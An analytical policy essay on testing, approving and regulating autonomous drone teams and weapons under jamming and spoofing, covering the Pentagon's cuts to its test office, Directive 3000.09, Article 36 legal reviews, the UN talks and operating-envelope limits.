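In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate redundant work and anything the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the resulting cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had been cancelled or had finished testing.

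Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. They also worried that the armed services could avoid operational testing through a fast-track process called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts.

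GAO found a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. It also noted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

GAO considered the Pentagon's technical comments on the draft. The report contains no formal reply from the Pentagon, and GAO made no recommendations that would have required one. DOT&E is now analysing its own workforce and workload. In 2025, Hegseth justified the cuts by predicting that they would save $300 million a year and speed up the delivery of weapons. In November of that year, he said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

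Some members of Congress wrote in an August letter that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts and had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations from 2025 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

### Faster fielding or more testing first

The best argument for fast fielding is that interference changes quickly. The Excalibur shell lost most of its accuracy in Ukraine within six weeks, whereas major American weapons programmes expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first version, according to GAO. A long test can end up evaluating a system against a jammer that is no longer in use. Trent Emeneker of the Defense Innovation Unit told Defense News that engineers should work alongside soldiers and test in the field constantly. Late testing also makes faults more expensive to fix, as it did with the F-35.

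But learning from use works best when failures are easy to see and explain. When a drone's video link breaks up, its crew knows at once that something is wrong. If slow spoofing leads a whole team of drones astray, they may not return, and their logs will be lost with them. Software updates can also break functions that used to work. Schmidt and Guertin argue that many serious failures arise where separate systems meet, and companies may miss these if each tests only its own product. As former heads of DOT&E, they have an interest in its survival, and their warning that swarms can work in the laboratory but fail under jamming is based on examples, not measurements. Still, a company competing for an order has little incentive to search for such failures itself.

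Fast development and independent testing are compatible, and GAO supports both. Developers could update their software as often as they like and rerun a common set of tests each time. Independent testers could then check the results and add conditions the developers have not seen. This would require testers who understand electronic warfare, one of the areas where DOT&E's staff reported gaps.

The amount of testing a system should get before use depends on who could be harmed. A cheap reconnaissance drone over an empty area can reasonably enter service with known weaknesses, as long as its crew knows about them. A team that flies over people or shares a harbour with other boats should enter service only after tests show that its lost-link rules work for the whole team, because bystanders have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

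### A test plan for a team

The five factors in the table can form the basis of a plan in which each stage guides the next:

1. Simulate all 1,024 combinations, with 100 missions each. The total of 102,400 is slightly below the 112,500 missions that Lott and Honary simulated, though a detailed model would need more computing time. Rank the combinations by failures and collisions.
2. Run the 16 combinations in the grid, and the ten worst from the simulation, on real hardware fed simulated signals. If the results differ greatly from the simulation, correct the model and repeat the first stage.
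3. Fly a real team in the combinations that a range permits. Alternate flights with the interference on and off, so that software bugs are not mistaken for jamming. Record the signals actually present, and add simulated agents to increase the supervisor's load.
4. Let independent testers choose further conditions without telling the developers, and let them change the interference during a mission.
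5. Run at least 59 missions to support each of the most important claims, such as that the team stays within its permitted area after losing satellite navigation. Those missions should include the conditions most likely to make the claim false.
6. Repeat the hardware tests after every software update, and add any new failure found in service to the list of conditions.

Each run should continue after the interference stops so that the team has time to recover. Testers should separately record mission success, collisions, position error, time out of contact and the supervisor's workload. The supervisors should be people who did not build the system, unlike the OFFSET commanders.

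The plan would test combinations that separate trials of radios, navigation and supervisors leave out, but it cannot prove that a team is safe against every opponent.

### What to publish

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Members of Congress argue in a letter that the law requires an unclassified version that anyone may distribute.

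The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for some details. Test reports should not reveal the frequencies a team uses, the signal strength at which its links fail, the size of a false shift that its software misses, or which attacks worked best. But an overall success rate under broadly described interference would give an opponent little practical help, and it would let buyers, crews and the public compare systems. For each test of a team, the organisers should publish:

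- how many machines and missions took part, and how many missions failed, stopped early or never started;
- what counted as success, and whether the agents depended on one another to achieve it;
- whether the interference affected links, navigation or sensors, whether it affected them together, and whether the opponent could adapt;
- the date of the test and the version of the software;
- how many supervisors there were, how much practice they had and how heavy their workload was;
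- who supplied the interference, who ran the test and who paid for it.

If even the success rate is too sensitive to publish while a system is in use, the organisers could give it to the crews immediately and publish it once a newer version replaces the one they tested.

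## Rules for approving and using these systems

Test results help decide whether a team may enter service and what it may do there. Jamming makes both decisions especially hard for armed teams, because a person can approve or cancel an attack only over a working link. If a weapon has to wait for approval, an opponent can stop it with a jammer, so armies that face heavy jamming have a strong reason to let machines choose targets alone. But if a weapon works without a link, nobody can call it off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Russian drone that had chosen its own aim point in Zaporizhzhia hit an apartment building on the way to that point. It was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which emitted radio traffic.

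### What the US directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, such as a team of search drones.

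The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, and does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Four of its other provisions bear directly on jamming:

- Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.
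- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- The definition of "failure" includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, which is a lower standard than the smallest possible risk.
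- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

If jamming prevents a weapon from reaching its operator, only one of the two options in the rule on time and area remains, which is to end the attack. The rule also works only if the weapon detects a problem, and a spoofed weapon may calculate that it is in the right place when it is not.

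The exemptions from senior approval are another weakness. Weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and aircraft, or uncrewed vehicles are exempt if they attack only objects and an operator supervises them. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop an attack even when the weapon fails. Since jamming counts as a cause of failure, a strict reading would exempt a weapon only if its operator could still stop it under jamming, which is hard when the stop order travels by radio. A looser reading would let a weapon skip senior approval because it has a supervisor, and then operate without one in combat.

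The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not pick new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The practical effect may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval. But Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A crew that has just lost its link has an obvious reason to switch such a weapon to full autonomy.

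The directive requires new approval for a modified weapon if its software, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. An unchanged weapon that faces a new jammer does not need new approval, although the armed services must monitor whether changed conditions call for more testing. The directive has no provision specifically about multi-agent teams. The closest provision requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which would include behaviour that arises only when several agents interact.

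This text may soon change because President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that ordered an update. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a 90-day deadline, which ended on 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Congress may also act, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

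### British and Chinese policy

The UK's wording is stricter than the American directive's, but the two may differ little in practice. In its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposes systems that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context, but it accepts that this involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance. A British drone could therefore comply while out of contact if its commander had set suitable limits before launch.

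China proposed a much narrower ban to the UN talks in 2022. It would prohibit a weapon only if it was lethal, operated without human control at any point, could not be stopped once started, had indiscriminate effects, and could learn to exceed its designers' expectations. A weapon with a working stop command would probably fall outside this ban, even if its crew expected jamming to block the command in every battle.

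### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

Reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to ask whether its users can distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The answer depends on how the weapon performs. Suppose that it attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 attacks in clear conditions and once in 20 under jamming and spoofing. If half of its attacks take place under interference, the overall error rate is

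$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.0255$$

or about 2.6 per cent, some 25 times the figure from the clean tests.

A weapon review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I cannot cover jammed conditions if it relies only on data collected without jamming. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol ties the review to a weapon's normal, expected use, which includes jamming for any weapon that an army buys because it can work without a communications link. States can argue that Article 36 does not require them to foresee every misuse, but operating such a weapon under jamming is not misuse. Some data collected without jamming remain valid, such as measurements of the warhead's blast, but data on navigation, coordination and the supervisor's ability to intervene do not apply to jammed conditions.

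Lawyers can approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing its use only where it can determine its position without satellites. They should review the whole team as well as each machine. Twelve drones that each passed review may form a new method of warfare once they share target reports, because one false report can then misdirect all of them.

Enforcement is weak. Each state reviews its own weapons, few publish the results, and no international body checks them.

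### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. An expert group was given a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

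The treaty's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

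Both assessments are reasonable. Governments moved from listing elements to developing an instrument, but any state that opposes binding rules can still use the consensus requirement to block them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. However, states lack an agreed list of specific prohibitions and restrictions.

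### Control before launch or control throughout

Supporters of onboard autonomy argue that people can control a weapon before launch by choosing where it operates, for how long, and which types of target it can attack. Analysts writing in *War on the Rocks* expect American forces to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons such as artillery shells lack, since nobody can recall a shell after firing it.

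The Pentagon approved revised guidance on targeting in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the guidance states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

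Opponents reply that the person who launches such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability. One of them, Stop Killer Robots, would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC (2026) also wants to ban weapons that target people, but it would allow some other autonomous weapons to be used against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It therefore accepts that limits set in advance can work for some targets, although it has long wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off too.

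Much of the disagreement turns on how far the situation can change after the last human decision. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one has arrived $t$ minutes after the last check is

$$1 - e^{-t/60}$$

This is under 1 per cent after half a minute, the flight time of a shell, 15 per cent after ten minutes and 63 per cent after an hour. The comparison with artillery is therefore fair for a short attack but misleading for a drone that searches for an hour. Limits set in advance are most convincing for brief attacks on distinctive military objects at sea or over empty ground. In a town, a time limit short enough to protect civilians might leave the weapon too little time to find a target.

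These numbers do not resolve the objection about accountability. A commander who sets sensible limits may cause few wrongful deaths, but it may still be unclear who is responsible for each one.

Some weapons avoid the problem by ending the mission when they lose contact. The head of a Danish drone maker told Nordic Defence Sector that a person always confirms the target, and that the company's Raptor drone destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio uplink for a prolonged period. This keeps the decision with a person, but it also lets an opponent destroy the drones by jamming them for long enough, and the falling debris could endanger people below.

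### What a boundary is worth when the position is false

In September 2026 news outlets reported a Swedish test from the previous January, in which a drone chose its own target and bombed it. The start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software and BAE Systems Bofors the drone. The headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes the drone as relying on a human-drawn map. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* adds that the drone located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it within 320 seconds. People had set the mission's parameters, and a pilot stood by to take over.

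The mission did not need communications, so the test shows that a small onboard computer can find and rank targets by itself. It does not show what happens when nobody can intervene, because the pilot was there as a failsafe.

A boundary on a map limits the position that the drone calculates, which may not be its true position. Suppose that the permitted area is a square with sides of length $s$, and that spoofing shifts the drone's calculated position by $a$ in one direction along the sides and $b$ in the other. If the drone searches the whole square as it calculates it, the share of the search that falls outside the real one is

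$$1 - \left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\left(1-\frac{b}{s}\right)$$

If a drone is assigned to search the whole of a square 2 km on each side, and its position readings are shifted 500 m to the east, 25 per cent of the area it searches would lie outside the square. The drone's own records would show no violation. The recorded positions of its targets would be shifted by the same amount, so a lorry 300 m beyond the western edge would appear to be 200 m inside.

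The published accounts describe no spoofing in the Swedish test. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which describes a separate demonstration, lists GPS drift as one source of position error, so the system in that demonstration probably used satellite positions at least some of the time.

Commanders can allow for a known error by drawing the boundary further in. A margin of 60 m on every side of the 2 km square leaves 88 per cent of the area, while a margin of 450 m, the inertial drift after five minutes in the earlier example, leaves 30 per cent. No fixed margin is enough against spoofing, since the false shift can keep growing. A boundary along a coast or river that the drone's camera can recognise would be safer, at least in daylight and clear weather.

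Other kinds of limit depend less on position:

| Limit | What the team needs in order to obey it | Effect of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Area | True positions | Jamming makes positions drift, and spoofing can shift them without warning |
| Time | A clock on each agent | Very little, if the clock ignores satellite time after launch |
| Type of target | Working cameras and recognition software | Little direct effect from radio jamming, but decoys and smoke can cause mistakes |
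| Number of attacks | Messages between agents | A team that splits can lose count |

Time is the most dependable of these limits. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a small fraction of a second in ten minutes. A time limit also restricts distance. In still air, a drone that flies at 20 m/s and must stop after 320 seconds cannot get more than 6.4 km from its launch point, whatever position its receiver gives.

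A team of drones may make more attacks than its commander approved. If four drones have permission to destroy one vehicle and then split into two pairs, each pair may attack a different vehicle. The commander can prevent this by giving the permission to one specific drone before launch, but then the task fails if that drone fails.

### Civil rules

Civil regulators also expect a drone to have a lost-link rule. EU product rules from 2019 require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. For riskier flights, including most of those beyond the pilot's sight, the operator usually has to assess the risks and describe its emergency procedures before the national aviation authority gives permission. These duties mainly concern single aircraft, so twelve drones could each comply and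 still converge on one landing site.

International law prohibits much of the interference. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio spectrum, states must not allow their stations to cause harmful interference to other countries' radio services. The ITU's Radio Regulations also forbid false or misleading signals, which would cover spoofing. However, the constitution leaves states free to run their military radio installations and requires them to prevent interference from these only as far as possible. The ITU can take up complaints but cannot punish states that ignore them. Designers of civil multi-agent systems should therefore expect interference even where the law forbids it.

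### Ways to allow for the testing gap

The most useful way for approvals to allow for the difference between tests and service is to limit each one to a tested operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Other measures help keep that envelope accurate.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval limited to a tested envelope | The officials who approve a weapon, or the aviation authority for civil teams | A spoofed team leaves the envelope without detecting it, or a commander exceeds it in an emergency |
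| Supervisor limits for degraded conditions | Commanders, or the aviation authority as a condition of permission to fly | Staff are busy elsewhere when the interference starts |
| Retesting after software changes | A testing office or certification body | Developers class a major change as minor |
| Incident reporting | Accident investigators and military safety centres | Lost machines leave no logs, and crews fear blame |
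| Independent testers | Legislators, through laws and budgets | The testers lose staff, access to ranges or knowledge of current jammers |

An operating envelope is useful only if the team can detect when it is outside the limits. "Suitable for contested environments" is too vague for that. An approval for a team of twelve might require each agent to have heard from at least eight teammates in the last ten seconds and from the supervisor in the last ten minutes, and to have two independent position sources that agree within 30 m. If any condition failed, the agents would leave by their preplanned routes. The approval should also state the team's size, because a network that works with twelve agents may overload its radio channel with forty. The main drawback is that the team would sometimes withdraw when it could have continued safely.

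Limits on how many vehicles one person may supervise should account for the worst conditions in the envelope. In the earlier fan-out example, one person could supervise 30 vehicles in normal conditions but only 10 under interference. A flat limit of 10 would waste most of the supervisor's capacity in normal conditions. A regulator could instead allow 30, provided that at least 20 could wait safely without help for as long as the backlog might last. In the United States, the FAA could already impose this condition through the waiver a pilot normally needs to fly more than one small drone at a time.

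Full retesting after every software update is unrealistic. If a developer issued an update every week and testers flew 59 missions each time to support a single safety claim, they would need 3,068 missions a year. Automated hardware tests could cover every update, and testers could fly new missions only when a change affects navigation, coordination or lost-link rules. Learned policies make it harder to tell which updates need new flights, because retraining a network to improve one behaviour can alter others. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features, but it leaves some of the extra tests to the discretion of DOT&E, the office that the Pentagon cut in 2025.

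Incident reporting has worked in civil aviation. For example, the operator of the Melbourne light show changed its procedures after the accident. Reports on teams operating under interference should cover near-collisions, attacks or flights outside the permitted area, and orders that reached only some agents. They should also give the total number of missions.

Logs are the weak point because they can be lost with the drone. In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which Tom's Hardware also describes, a laboratory computer kept recording after Scaleout cut its connection, then sent the backlog in order of priority when contact returned. A drone that never comes back cannot send its backlog. Drones in a team could store copies of one another's latest data, but this would increase radio traffic.

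Independent testers need to report failures to someone who can withhold approval. Smaller countries may not be able to afford their own test ranges and jammers, but they could share them with allies, as Australia, the UK and the US did in the TORVICE trial. Each government would then have to let the others see how its machines fail.
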